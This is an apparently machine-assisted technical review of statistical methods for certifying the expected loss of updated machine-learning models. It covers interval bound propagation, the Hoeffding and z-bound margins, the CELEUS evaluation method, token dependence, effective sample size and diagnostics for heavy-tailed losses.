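The optimizer needs an upper bound on the loss that any model in the box could have on a given example. Interval bound propagation computes this bound by replacing every number in the network's calculation with an interval. In each layer, the intervals for the parameters and the incoming values determine the intervals for the outgoing values, and the last layer yields an interval for each logit. Cross-entropy is highest when the correct answer has its lowest possible logit and every other answer has its highest, so the loss at those logits bounds the loss of every model in the box.

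Suppose there are three possible answers, and the trained model gives the correct one a logit of 2.5 and the others 0. The loss is ln(1 + 2e^(−2.5)), or 0.15 nats. If each logit can move by up to 0.5 within the box, the worst case is 2.0 for the correct answer and 0.5 for the others. The loss is then 0.37 nats, and no model in the box can have a higher loss on this example.

The cap is never too low, but it can be too high, because the extreme logits may require incompatible parameter values. This slack grows with the network's depth and width. In their language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fit the box only to a final linear layer, which classifies texts from the numerical representations a frozen language model produces.

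The cap covers every model in the box, but only for one example, and another example may have a far higher cap. The certifier must still estimate an average over inputs from a sample, and cross-entropy has no upper bound across inputs.

### Three margins

The paper gives three familiar margins for this estimate: Chebyshev's, Hoeffding's simple one and the z-bound's. The table shows their values at β = 0.05 for the developer's 1,000 losses and for an error rate of 10% measured on 1,000 examples.

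| What the certifier knows | Margin | Cross-entropy (nats) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Chebyshev | 0.085 if σ = 0.60 | 0.071 if σ is at most 0.5 |
| Range | Hoeffding | 0.387 if the range is 10 | 0.039 |
| Neither | z-bound | 0.031 | 0.016 |

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assume that the variance is finite when they introduce the Chebyshev margin, but calculating the margin requires the variance or an upper bound on it. With Hoeffding's margin and a loss range of 10 nats, even a model with zero loss on every answer would fail at a threshold of δ = 0.25, because the margin alone exceeds the threshold. The model would need 2,397 answers to pass.

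The z-bound has the smallest margin, and they call it effective in practice for large samples. But they add that "it remains an asymptotic approximation" and restrict their formal guarantees to losses with a known range. Cross-entropy must therefore be clipped, which leaves the loss above the ceiling uncertified. They consider this a minor restriction, since most performance measures have a natural range or can reasonably be given one.

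The experiments avoid the problem by certifying accuracy. Two sets of experiments split images, handwritten digits in one and photographs in the other, into five tasks of two classes each. In the language experiments, a classifier learns to detect hate speech in one collection of comments and is then updated on five others, and a sentiment classifier trained on English reviews is updated on other languages. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the optimizer uses the average probability of the correct class instead, but the final certificate is for accuracy itself. The appendix gives the cap for cross-entropy, but no experiment certifies an expected cross-entropy.

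The hate-speech certificates are for macro-accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Hoeffding's margin for macro-accuracy is wider when one class is rare. With 900 harmless comments and 100 hateful ones, the margin is 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a simple average over all 1,000 comments, because half of the macro-accuracy score depends on only 100 comments.

### One bound for every model in the box

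The paper derives its margins for a single updated model, but a box contains infinitely many models. A later developer may choose any of them, even one trained on the test sample. That model's average loss on the sample could be far below its expected loss.

The remedy is to apply the bound to the worst-case loss on each example. For each test example, let W be the highest loss any model in the box could have on it, or the cap on that loss from interval bound propagation. The expected value of W is at least the expected loss of every model in the box. If the box was fixed before the certifier drew the sample, an upper bound on the expected value of W therefore bounds the expected loss of every model in the box, with no correction for the number of models.

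Suppose the developer's 900 zero losses have caps of 0.01 nats and the 100 losses of 2 nats have caps of 2.2. The mean cap is 0.229, the standard deviation is 0.657 and the z-bound is 0.263, so the box fails at a threshold of 0.25. A smaller box with caps of 0.005 and 2.1 has a z-bound of 0.247 and passes. The original model's z-bound was already 0.231, which leaves little room for updates.

Hoeffding's bound also permits a slightly better statistic, the highest average loss that any single model in the box has on the sample. The model in the box with the highest *expected* loss has a sample average no higher than this, and its margin is the same as every other model's. So the highest average plus the margin fails as a bound only if Hoeffding's bound fails for that one model. This argument does not work for the z-bound, because the margin then depends on that model's own standard deviation,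 and nobody knows which model it is.

The paper defines its final certificate as the highest average, but interval bound propagation computes the average of the caps. That average is suitable for either bound, but it can be needlessly high because different models may fail on different examples. If one model fails on half of the examples and another fails on the other half, each has an error rate of 50%, while the average of the worst cases is 100%.

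### What the algorithm listing leaves out

The guarantee also requires test data that played no part in choosing the model or the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for an evaluation set held out from training, but their main algorithm listing does not use one. Its first three lines draw a data set, train the model on it, and pass the same data to the routine that computes the box. The listing repeats these steps for each later task. It contains neither β nor a margin, and the tables of experimental settings also omit β.

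After the optimizer stops, the method computes a final certificate from the average worst-case loss. The formula does not specify which examples to use, so the experiments may have used held-out ones. A careful developer would need separate datasets for training the model, shaping the box and certifying it.

Reusing the shaping data is risky because the optimizer can freely widen the interval of any parameter that has no effect on those examples. If a parameter multiplies a feature that is zero in every shaping example, for instance, an input that does have the feature could then have an enormous worst-case loss. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues observe a milder form of this behavior, in which their optimizer seems to favor parameters that contribute little to the output.

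With cross-entropy, this can recreate the case of the model with a loss of 200 nats on one answer in 2,000. Suppose one input in 2,000 has the feature, with a value of 1, and the box lets the parameter for each of two classes move by 100. The gap between the two logits can then shift by 200, so the worst-case loss on such an input is about 200 nats, which adds 0.10 nats to the expected worst-case loss. Most fresh samples of 1,000 inputs contain no such input, so even a correct split of the data would not make the z-bound reliable. With accuracy, the same inputs could add at most 0.0005 to the error rate.

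Limiting the width of every interval in advance would make a strict bound possible if the features also have known ranges, because the box would then cap every logit, and therefore cross-entropy, for all inputs.

The method also certifies several boxes per run, which it saves at regular intervals during the optimization because the best ones for later learning tend to appear early. The settings allow up to 10 saved boxes per run for the digits, 35 for the texts and 100 for the photographs. The developer later projects an update into the nearest box or the one that works best on the new task. If all certificates use the same sample, the developer must divide β by the number of boxes, as when comparing several models. With Hoeffding's bound, this increases the margin by a factor of only 1.33 for 10 boxes and 1.59 for 100. If each box contains the previous one, the developer can avoid dividing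 β by testing from the smallest box upwards and stopping at the first failure.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues handle the same issue explicitly. Their certificate for changes in a classifier's predictions uses fresh draws and covers a fixed list of candidate updates, so it remains valid when the developer picks from the list after seeing those draws. They also tried a safety margin of 10% below the limit on the change. With the margin, more than 93% of updates both met the limit and kept most of the possible gain, compared with about half without it.

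Failure probabilities also add up over tasks, so a model that must stay safe on five tasks, each certified at β = 0.05, may violate at least one certificate up to 25% of the time. In a version of the algorithm that stores old data, the developer recomputes the box from 200 examples of each earlier task. Hoeffding's margin for 200 examples is 8.7 percentage points of accuracy, a large part of the accuracy such a certificate could guarantee.

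A later certificate for model updates, from *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), follows stricter rules. The developer declares before training which kinds of input an update should affect, and the certificate bounds how often the model's decisions change on all other inputs. Each input scores 1 if the decision changed and 0 otherwise, so the scores are naturally bounded. The audit inputs must be independent draws that the developer did not use to train or select the update. The certificate remains valid even if the developer checks the result after every input. To certify a change rate of at most 5% with a failure probability of 0.05, it requires at least 158 inputs, even if no decision changes. A binomial bound with a sample size fixed in advance requires 59.

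Their measurements also show a weakness of certifying accuracy. After medical and legal updates to two models, accuracy on other topics changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7% to 13% of the decisions on those topics switched between right and wrong. Such an update could pass an accuracy certification because the newly right and newly wrong decisions cancel out.

### The largest observed loss as a ceiling

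*CELEUS* (2026) describes a method for evaluating a language model with as few labelled examples as possible. The evaluator starts with a large pool of examples and reveals one correct answer at a time. A smaller language model helps choose informative examples and estimate the losses not yet seen. After each answer, the evaluator updates an interval for the mean loss, stopping when the interval is narrow enough.

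Under such repeated checking, ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often than their stated error rate. The method instead uses the betting approach of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, whose guarantee covers all rounds at once, so the evaluator may stop at any time. The smaller model's guesses affect only the width of the interval, because the method corrects them using each newly revealed loss, with more weight on losses that were less likely to be selected.

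The interval covers the mean loss of the pool. To cover the mean of the population the pool came from, the method widens the interval at each end by Hoeffding's margin for the whole pool. Both the interval and the widening require a range for the loss.

The paper also measures the effect of reusing data. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, uses the losses already seen to divide the pool into groups, then computes its interval from the same losses. In a simulation where the groups had no real connection to the losses, its intervals missed the true mean 16.1% of the time instead of the permitted 5%. All the losses in this simulation were 0 or 1, so the failure did not require skewed or unbounded losses.

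Most of the experiments in *CELEUS* use right-or-wrong scores, but one uses cross-entropy. It tests older open-weight models such as Llama-3-70B on sentiment classification (SST-2), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and news topics (AG News). The ceiling is the largest loss in the pool. With this ceiling, the intervals missed the mean in at most two of 300 runs for each data set and method (0.0% to 0.7%), well below the permitted 5%.

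The paper states that these figures do not establish a guarantee for the population. The theorem requires a ceiling set before the evaluator looks at the labels, but the evaluator can find the largest loss in the pool only by looking at every label. The population may also contain larger losses than the pool. Repeating the experiment cannot reveal this, because all runs on a data set draw from the same pool. The runs test whether the interval covers the pool's mean, and the largest loss in the pool is a true ceiling for that test.

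This matters less for larger pools. SST-2 has 68,221 examples, and a pool that size has a 5% chance of missing a kind of example that occurs once in 22,800. To raise the population mean by 0.05 nats, the target width of the intervals, such examples would need losses about 1,140 nats above the rest, which is hard to imagine for a one-word answer. For a pool of 1,000, the corresponding figure is only 17 nats, as in the earlier example.

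For the developer with 1,000 answers, the observed maximum is therefore no better than the z-bound. The largest loss in the sample is 2 nats, which occurs in 100 answers. If 2 nats were a true ceiling, the exact binomial bound of 11.7% on the frequency of such losses would give an upper bound of 0.234 nats on the expected loss, and the model would pass. But most samples from the model with an expected loss of 0.30 contain no 200-nat answer, and they typically yield the same ceiling and bound. Like the sample standard deviation, the observed maximum is too low in exactly the samples where the mean is too low. If all 1,000 losses are zero, the ceiling and the upper bound are also zero.

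### Fixing the ceiling in advance

In a second cross-entropy experiment, the researchers set the ceiling before the evaluation started. They first removed every example with a loss above 3 nats, where the model gave the correct label a probability below 5%. They then ran the method with ceilings of 3, 3.5 and 4 nats. The table shows how many labels the method needed to reach a width of 0.05 nats. The shares of removed examples are estimates from the percentages in *CELEUS*, assuming that the pools were otherwise unchanged.

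| Data set | Examples removed | Labels, ceiling of 3 | Ceiling of 3.5 | Ceiling of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | about 0.5% | 27,246 | 42,064 | 55,629 |
| MMLU | about 1.6% | 10,824 | 16,180 | 25,916 |
| AG News | about 18% | 24,987 | 36,903 | 57,292 |

The losses are the same in each row, so the extra labels are needed only because the ceiling is more cautious. Much of the increase comes from the step from pool to population. With about 67,900 examples left in SST-2, Hoeffding's margins at both ends take up 0.034 of the permitted width of 0.05 at a ceiling of 3 nats, and 0.045 at a ceiling of 4. Above 4.4 nats, no number of labels from this pool would be enough. A ceiling of 10 nats would require a pool of more than 350,000.

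Removing examples is also more drastic than clipping, which would still count each of their losses as 3 nats. On AG News, the removed examples contributed at least 0.54 nats to the original mean, more than ten times the width of the final interval. The paper acknowledges that filtering changes the quantity being estimated and requires inspecting every loss first. For actual use, it recommends clipping at a level chosen beforehand, in which case the certificate applies to the mean clipped loss.

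*CELEUS* tests open-ended safety with a bounded score, a classifier's rating of each generated text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Its interval reaches a width of 0.05 after a median of 529 ratings. The mean toxicity in the pool is only 0.047, so an interval of that width is about as large as the mean it estimates.

### How skewed are real losses?

Knowing the typical skewness of language models' losses would help the developer judge the z-bound. A limited search found no published figure for the skewness of cross-entropy per answer. The available evidence is about the general shape of the distribution, mostly for single tokens.

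*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning written by other models. After training, the token losses have "a severe long-tail distribution", in which a minority of tokens have distinctly high losses. The tail is much thicker for reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b than for DeepSeek-R1's. Skewness measured on one source of text may therefore be wrong for another.

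Many of these high-loss tokens are not mistakes. For DeepSeek-R1 they include "Perhaps" and "Another", which open a new line of thought, and for gpt-oss-120b they include "Thus" and "yields". Several words would often work equally well at such points, so the model cannot give any of them a high probability. Cross-entropy can therefore be large even when the model has not failed, which is a reason to use short, fixed answers when the loss is supposed to measure safety.

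The average loss does not determine the tail either. *SuperBPE* (2025) compares a language model whose tokens can span several words with one whose tokens cannot. The two models have very similar average losses per byte, but the one with multi-word tokens makes fewer predictions with very high or very low loss. Two models with the same sample mean may therefore need quite different sample sizes for the same certificate.

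The exact skewness of token losses is not enough to determine the skewness of answer losses. If an answer's loss is the sum of 20 independent token losses, each with a skewness of 10, its skewness is 10/√20, or about 2.2. If the token losses rise and fall together, the answer's skewness can be as high as 10. By the earlier rule for β = 0.05, the first case requires about 600 answers and the second about 12,100.

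The share of examples removed in the second *CELEUS* experiment is the closest thing to evidence about whole answers, because each answer is a single label. For the same group of models, losses above 3 nats were roughly 36 times as common on AG News as on SST-2. The experiment does not report skewness, but this difference suggests that a figure from one task may not apply to another.

### Why tokens are not independent samples

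Tokens from one text are not independent samples, so a developer with too few answers cannot simply count tokens instead. The 1,000 answers may contain 20,000 tokens, and a few hundred documents may contain a million, but the tokens in each text share its language, topic and style, and the loss on each token depends on what came before. An unfamiliar name may add many nats of loss at its first appearance and almost none afterwards. A wrong interpretation of a passage may keep the loss high for many tokens.

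Even very weak dependence between tokens matters when texts are long. Suppose 100 documents have 1,000 tokens each, and the losses of any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the sample mean is then 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11 times what it would be for independent tokens, so the 100,000 tokens give about the same precision as 9,100 independent ones. A z-bound that ignored this would fail about 31% of the time instead of 5%, even with a perfect normal approximation. Longer extracts from the same documents would not help much, because the precision can never exceed that of 10,000 independent tokens.

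*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* therefore treats each document as one sample and defines its loss as the average over its tokens. The certificate then covers the mean loss per document, in which a short document counts as much as a long one. If one document has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3 nats and another has 10,000 tokens with an average of 1 nat, the mean per document is 2 nats, while the mean per token is 1.02. The developer has to decide which mean the threshold applies to.

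The token-level bound of Lotfi and colleagues handles the dependence between tokens by subtracting from each token's loss its expected value given all the tokens before it. The differences average zero whatever came earlier, which makes them a martingale difference sequence and allows Azuma's inequality to be applied. But the bound covers only contexts already in the data, so a bound computed from a sample of easy documents would be correct for their contexts but wouldn't cover hard ones.

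Cutting documents into chunks of equal length does not restore independence either, because chunks of one document resemble each other. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* points out that chunks drawn at random from a fixed collection are still independent draws from that collection, however similar the chunks are. A developer could use such draws to certify the average loss on an existing archive, but not on documents written later.

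## The 2026 result on how much of a sample counts

A test of 1,000 answers can carry less information than its size suggests, either because the losses are dependent or because most of the variance comes from answers too rare to turn up in the test. In the second case, which can occur even when the losses are independent, we can learn little from the sample about how far its mean may be from the expected loss. In October 2026, Hammouda and colleagues used this idea to refine the 1956 theorem. They sorted the distributions with finite variance by a parameter α, between 0 and 1, and worked out how wide a valid confidence interval has to be at each value.

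### The share of the variance that a sample can show

Roughly, α is the share of the variance that comes from losses common enough to appear in the sample. For the exact definition, write ξ for a loss's distance from the mean in standard deviations, (loss − μ)/σ. The average of ξ² over all losses is 1, so whatever a group of losses contributes to that average is the group's share of the variance. Pick a candidate share γ and count only the losses for which ξ² is at most Nγ/ln(1/β). The candidate is admissible if these losses carry at least a share γ of the variance, and α is the largest admissible candidate:

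α = sup{γ : E[ξ² × 1(ξ² ≤ Nγ/ln(1/β))] ≥ γ}

Here E is the average over the whole distribution, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The cut-off on ξ² in effect limits how rare an extreme value can be. If a single extreme value with probability p carries almost all the variance, ξ² is about 1/p. This is within the largest possible cut-off, N/ln(1/β), only if p is at least ln(1/β)/N. For N = 1,000 and β = 0.05, that is the earlier limit of about one answer in 334.

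In the model with a loss of 200 nats on one answer in 2,000, σ is 4.51 nats, and the ordinary losses account for 1.8% of the variance. With 1,000 answers, even the largest cut-off excludes every loss more than 82 nats from the mean, so the 200-nat answers never count and α is 0.018. For a safe model with the same two-valued ordinary losses and no 200-nat answers, α is 1.

A certifier who knew σ could get an interval with length of order σ√(ln(1/β)/N), which is the best possible. Without σ, they have to estimate it from a sample that typically shows only the share α of the variance. Their estimate may therefore be only √α times the true value, so they must widen the interval by a factor of 1/√α to compensate. Its length becomes σ√(ln(1/β)/(Nα)), the same as for Nα answers with σ known, which is why Hammouda and colleagues call Nα the "effective sample size". For the dangerous model, 1,000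 answers count as about 18, and the length rises from about 0.25 to 1.8 nats, up to a constant factor.

### The two halves of the theorem

The first half of the result is that a suitable procedure exists if the certifier knows that α is at least some number α₀. For every distribution that meets this limit, the procedure's intervals contain the expected loss with probability at least 1 − β. With the same probability, their length is at most a constant times σ√(ln(1/β)/(Nα₀)). The certifier does not need to know σ or the exact value of α, but Nα₀ must be at least a constant times ln(1/β).

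The second half of the result is that a procedure valid for every distribution with α of at least α₀ cannot have shorter intervals, except by a constant factor, even when the actual losses are much better behaved. Such a procedure cannot use the data to establish that α is large and shorten its interval accordingly. Guarding against α = 0.018 makes the interval about seven times as wide as guarding only against α near 1, even when the model is safe.

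The procedure behind the first half has three steps.

1. Estimate the mean by the median of means.
2. Divide the sample into blocks, their number proportional to ln(1/β). In each block, average the squared distances of the losses from the estimated mean, and take the median of these averages as the estimated variance, σ̂².
3. Report the estimated mean plus or minus 5σ̂√(ln(1/β)/(Nα₀)).

With high probability, σ̂² lies between α₀σ²/4 and 10σ². It rarely exceeds the upper bound because a finite variance keeps most block averages moderate, and it rarely falls below the lower bound because each block contains enough of the common losses. Only the lower bound depends on α₀, and that bound is the one needed to limit σ² from above. The data alone can therefore give a lower limit on σ² but, as the 1956 theorem already implied, not an upper one.

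### Two models that a sample cannot separate

For the second half, Hammouda and colleagues compare two distributions that differ only in a rare part. This part has a probability of about ln(1/β)/N, or half that in one version of the proof. That version gives the following example for N = 1,000 and β = 0.05.

Both models have a loss of 0 or 1.2 nats, with equal probability, on all but one answer in 668. In the hard model, the remaining answers each have a loss of 49.6 nats, so the expected loss is 0.673 and α is about 0.09. In the easy model, they each have a loss of 0.67 nats, so the expected loss is 0.600 and α is 1.

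About 22% of samples from either model contain none of the rare answers, and these clean samples have the same distribution for both. A valid procedure may miss the hard model's mean, 0.673, in at most 5% of samples from that model, and the easy model's mean, 0.600, in at most 5% of samples from that one. So in at least 12% of all samples, the sample is clean and the interval contains both means, making it at least 0.073 nats long. No valid procedure can therefore give the easy model an interval shorter than 0.073 nats 95% of the time. As α in the hard model shrinks, the gap between the two means can grow in proportion to 1/√α.

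The 1956 proof used the same kind of mixture but let the rare loss grow without limit, so no finite bound held. A lower limit on α restricts how much of the variance can come from such a loss.

Hammouda and colleagues compare the rare values in these mixtures to catastrophic claims in an insurance portfolio. In their main construction, about three observations in a sample of 200 come from the rare part.

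### Agreement with the Central Limit Theorem

For any fixed distribution with finite, nonzero variance, α tends to 1 as the sample grows. The cut-off on ξ² rises in proportion to N, so it eventually includes the losses that account for nearly all the variance. The effective sample size then approaches the actual one, as one would expect from the Central Limit Theorem. How large the sample must be for this to happen depends on the distribution.

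For the one-in-2,000 model at β = 0.05, α stays at 0.018 until N reaches about 5,900. The 200-nat losses then fall within the cut-off, so α jumps to 1 and the effective sample size jumps from 107 to 5,900. The z-bound is still unreliable for this model, failing 19% of the time with 6,000 answers. A high α ensures that some interval of the usual order of length is valid, but its constant factor may have to be much larger than the z-bound's multiplier.

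The theorem also covers losses with infinite variance, but the length then shrinks more slowly as N grows. If only the average of |loss − μ|^1.5 is finite, for example, the length shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many answers instead of four times as many. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, had already shown that no method can achieve the usual 1/√N rate under such a condition.

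### The experiments

The same 2015 paper contains an older way to build intervals without knowing σ. It requires the average of any group of about N/ln(1/β) or more losses to have at least a one-third chance of falling on each side of the expected loss. The one-in-2,000 model does not meet this condition. An average of 333 of its losses falls below the expected loss about 85% of the time, because most groups of 333 contain no high-loss answer.

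Hammouda and colleagues compared this older robust method, their new robust method and Student's t on three mixtures labelled α = 1, 0.25 and 0.1. At α = 1, both robust methods reached the intended coverage with intervals of similar length. The older method became less reliable at 0.25, and its coverage fell well below the target at 0.1. Coverage for Student's t was also too low as α fell. The new method reached the intended coverage on all three mixtures, with wider intervals.

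The paper plots these results but doesn't list the coverage figures. For Student's t, the formulas for the mixtures imply that in large samples a nominal 95% interval misses the mean about 6%, 9% and 10% of the time. At α = 0.1, nearly all the misses occur because the sample contains too few of the rare values. For losses, these misses put the upper end of the interval below the mean, which happens about 10% of the time instead of the nominal 2.5%.

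The new method used a lower limit of α₀ = 0.25 in every run, including those labelled 0.1. Whether the theorem covers those runs depends on how one reads the label. If it means the share of the variance that the common observations carry, that share is only 9%, which is below the limit. Under the formal definition, however, α = 1, because a sample contains ln(1/β) rare values on average, just enough to put them within the cut-off. These runs therefore test the method only at the edge of the hard cases.

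### Constants

The theorem gives the length's dependence on N, α and β but leaves the constants unspecified, and a certificate can't be computed without them. For the dangerous model, Nα is 18 and ln(1/β) is 3, so the theorem's first half applies only if its constant is 6 or less. The proof also requires at least 150 ln(1/β) blocks, which would divide 1,000 answers into 449 blocks of two. The experiments used 7 ln(3/β) blocks, or 29, and a constant of 3.7, both calibrated on the well-behaved case.

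The factor of 5 in the interval also seems too small for the proof. The proof allows the estimated mean to be wrong by 10σ√(ln(1/β)/N) and σ̂ to be as low as σ√α₀/2, so the interval needs a factor of 20 to cover both errors. The larger factor does not change the order of the interval's length, but a developer would have to correct the formula before using it as a strict bound.

Suppose the developer nevertheless used the experiments' settings, with 3.7 in place of the 5. The upper end for the 1,000 answers with a mean of 0.20 nats would then usually lie between 0.4 and 0.5, far above the threshold of 0.25. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 24,000 answers, compared with 390 for the z-bound and 1,000 for betting with a ceiling of 10 nats.

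The wide margin is enough to cover the one-in-2,000 model's expected loss of 0.30. It would not be enough if that model's high-loss answers had losses of 1,000 nats instead of 200. The expected loss would then be 0.70, and α would be about 0.001, far below the assumed 0.25. The upper end would be too low in practically every sample, even those with a high-loss answer, because one or two blocks with such an answer out of 29 barely change the median.

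The certifier still needs a lower limit on α that it can justify. Hammouda and colleagues show that α is at least 1/4 if at least half of all losses lie between about 0.7 and 2 standard deviations from the mean. Checking this condition requires knowing the true σ, and skewed losses may not meet it. A ceiling on the loss is easier to justify. With 1,000 answers and β = 0.05, α is 1 if no loss exceeds 10 nats and σ is at least 0.55. But a developer with such a ceiling can instead use a betting bound, which has no unspecified constants.

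### What a sample can reveal about its own tail

Data can show that a variance is large but not that it is small, so evidence about the tail is one-sided. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that an observation 20 standard deviations from the mean rules out a thin-tailed distribution, but the absence of such observations does not rule out a thick-tailed one. The book's example is the Argentine stock market, where a single day in August 2019 changed the estimated tail.

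The certifier can check how much of the sample variance comes from the largest loss. In a sample from the one-in-2,000 model with no 200-nat answers, each of the largest losses contributes about 0.9% of the sum of squared deviations, whereas a single 200-nat answer would contribute 99%. The certifier can also plot the sample standard deviation as answers accumulate. For this model, it stays near 0.60 until the first 200-nat answer, which appears after a median of about 1,400 answers, and then jumps to about 5. If the variance is infinite, the standard deviation keeps climbing as the sample grows.

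Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) studied a closely related problem in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by weighting draws from another. A few huge weights can dominate the estimate, just as a few huge losses can dominate an average loss. The paper criticizes the usual practice of stopping once the estimated variance is small. It proves that for any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance is likely to fall below that tolerance, although some problems need arbitrarily larger samples for an accurate result. A small estimated variance is therefore necessary but not sufficient for accuracy.

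They propose the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights as a better check, with 0.01 as a possible limit, and give an example where it fails. Each weight is (M + 1)/2 with probability 1/M and 1/2 otherwise. The true average is 1, but a sample much smaller than M typically has an average of 1/2 and a misleadingly small ratio. They still expect the check to work in many natural problems. However, they average the ratio over many simulated samples, while a certifier with a single test set has only one value of it.

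A high ratio is also hard to interpret. The ratio of the largest value to the sum tends to zero whenever the mean is finite, but *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) shows that it can fall very slowly. In data on deaths from epidemics, the ratio behaved as it did in simulated lognormal data, so we could not use it to distinguish a lognormal tail from a heavier one. The difference hardly matters to a certifier, because either tail would make the z-bound unreliable at that sample size.

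Sample skewness cannot exceed √N, or 31.6 for N = 1,000, so it will always fall short of the one-in-2,000 model's true skewness of about 43 at that sample size. The downward bias is large in milder cases too. Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, drew 10,000 samples of 50 from a lognormal distribution with a skewness of 6.2, and the average sample skewness was 2.6. A certifier who used that average in the 121γ² rule would ask for about 830 answers instead of 4,600.

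A more elaborate check fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes, to the largest values. Its shape parameter k determines which moments are finite. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), the variance is finite if k is below 1/2, convergence to normality is faster below 1/3, and error estimates become unreliable above 0.7. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives a limit that depends on the number of draws N, the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(N), which is 0.67 for 1,000 draws. Values between 1/2 and 0.7 are acceptable only because Pareto smoothed importance sampling replaces the largest weights with smoother ones. The z-bound uses the plain mean, without smoothing, so a certifier should want k below 1/2 at least.

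However, finite moments are not enough to make the z-bound reliable. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) describes cases in which the variance is finite but samples of practical size behave as if it were infinite. In the one-in-2,000 model, every moment is finite and the z-bound still fails 61% of the time. Even a perfect test for finite moments would therefore not show whether the bound can be trusted.

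Such tests also depend on assumptions about the tail. *Subordinated Gaussian Random Fields* (2020) traces the tests from Benoit Mandelbrot's work in 1963 to recent bootstrap versions, one of which quickly loses accuracy for higher moments. The test in *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) assumes that a single parameter describes how fast the sample maximum grows. Without some such assumption, the 1956 difficulty returns, and *Testing the finiteness of the support of a distribution* (2012) shows that it also applies to tests of whether a quantity has finitely many possible values.

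Tail models can still improve on the z-bound when their assumptions about the tail are reasonable. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) treats the most extreme observations separately and assumes that the far tail is approximately Pareto, because "some assumption must be made". This makes the test more reliable for moderately heavy tails, where the largest observed losses are some evidence of larger ones to come. The test offers no protection if the losses jump from 2 nats to 200 with nothing in between, as they do in the one-in-2,000 model.

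For that model, the warning signs appear only in the 39% of samples that contain a high-loss answer, and the z-bound holds in those samples anyway. Relying on the z-bound only when no warning signs appear would therefore raise its failure rate for this model from 61% to nearly 100%.
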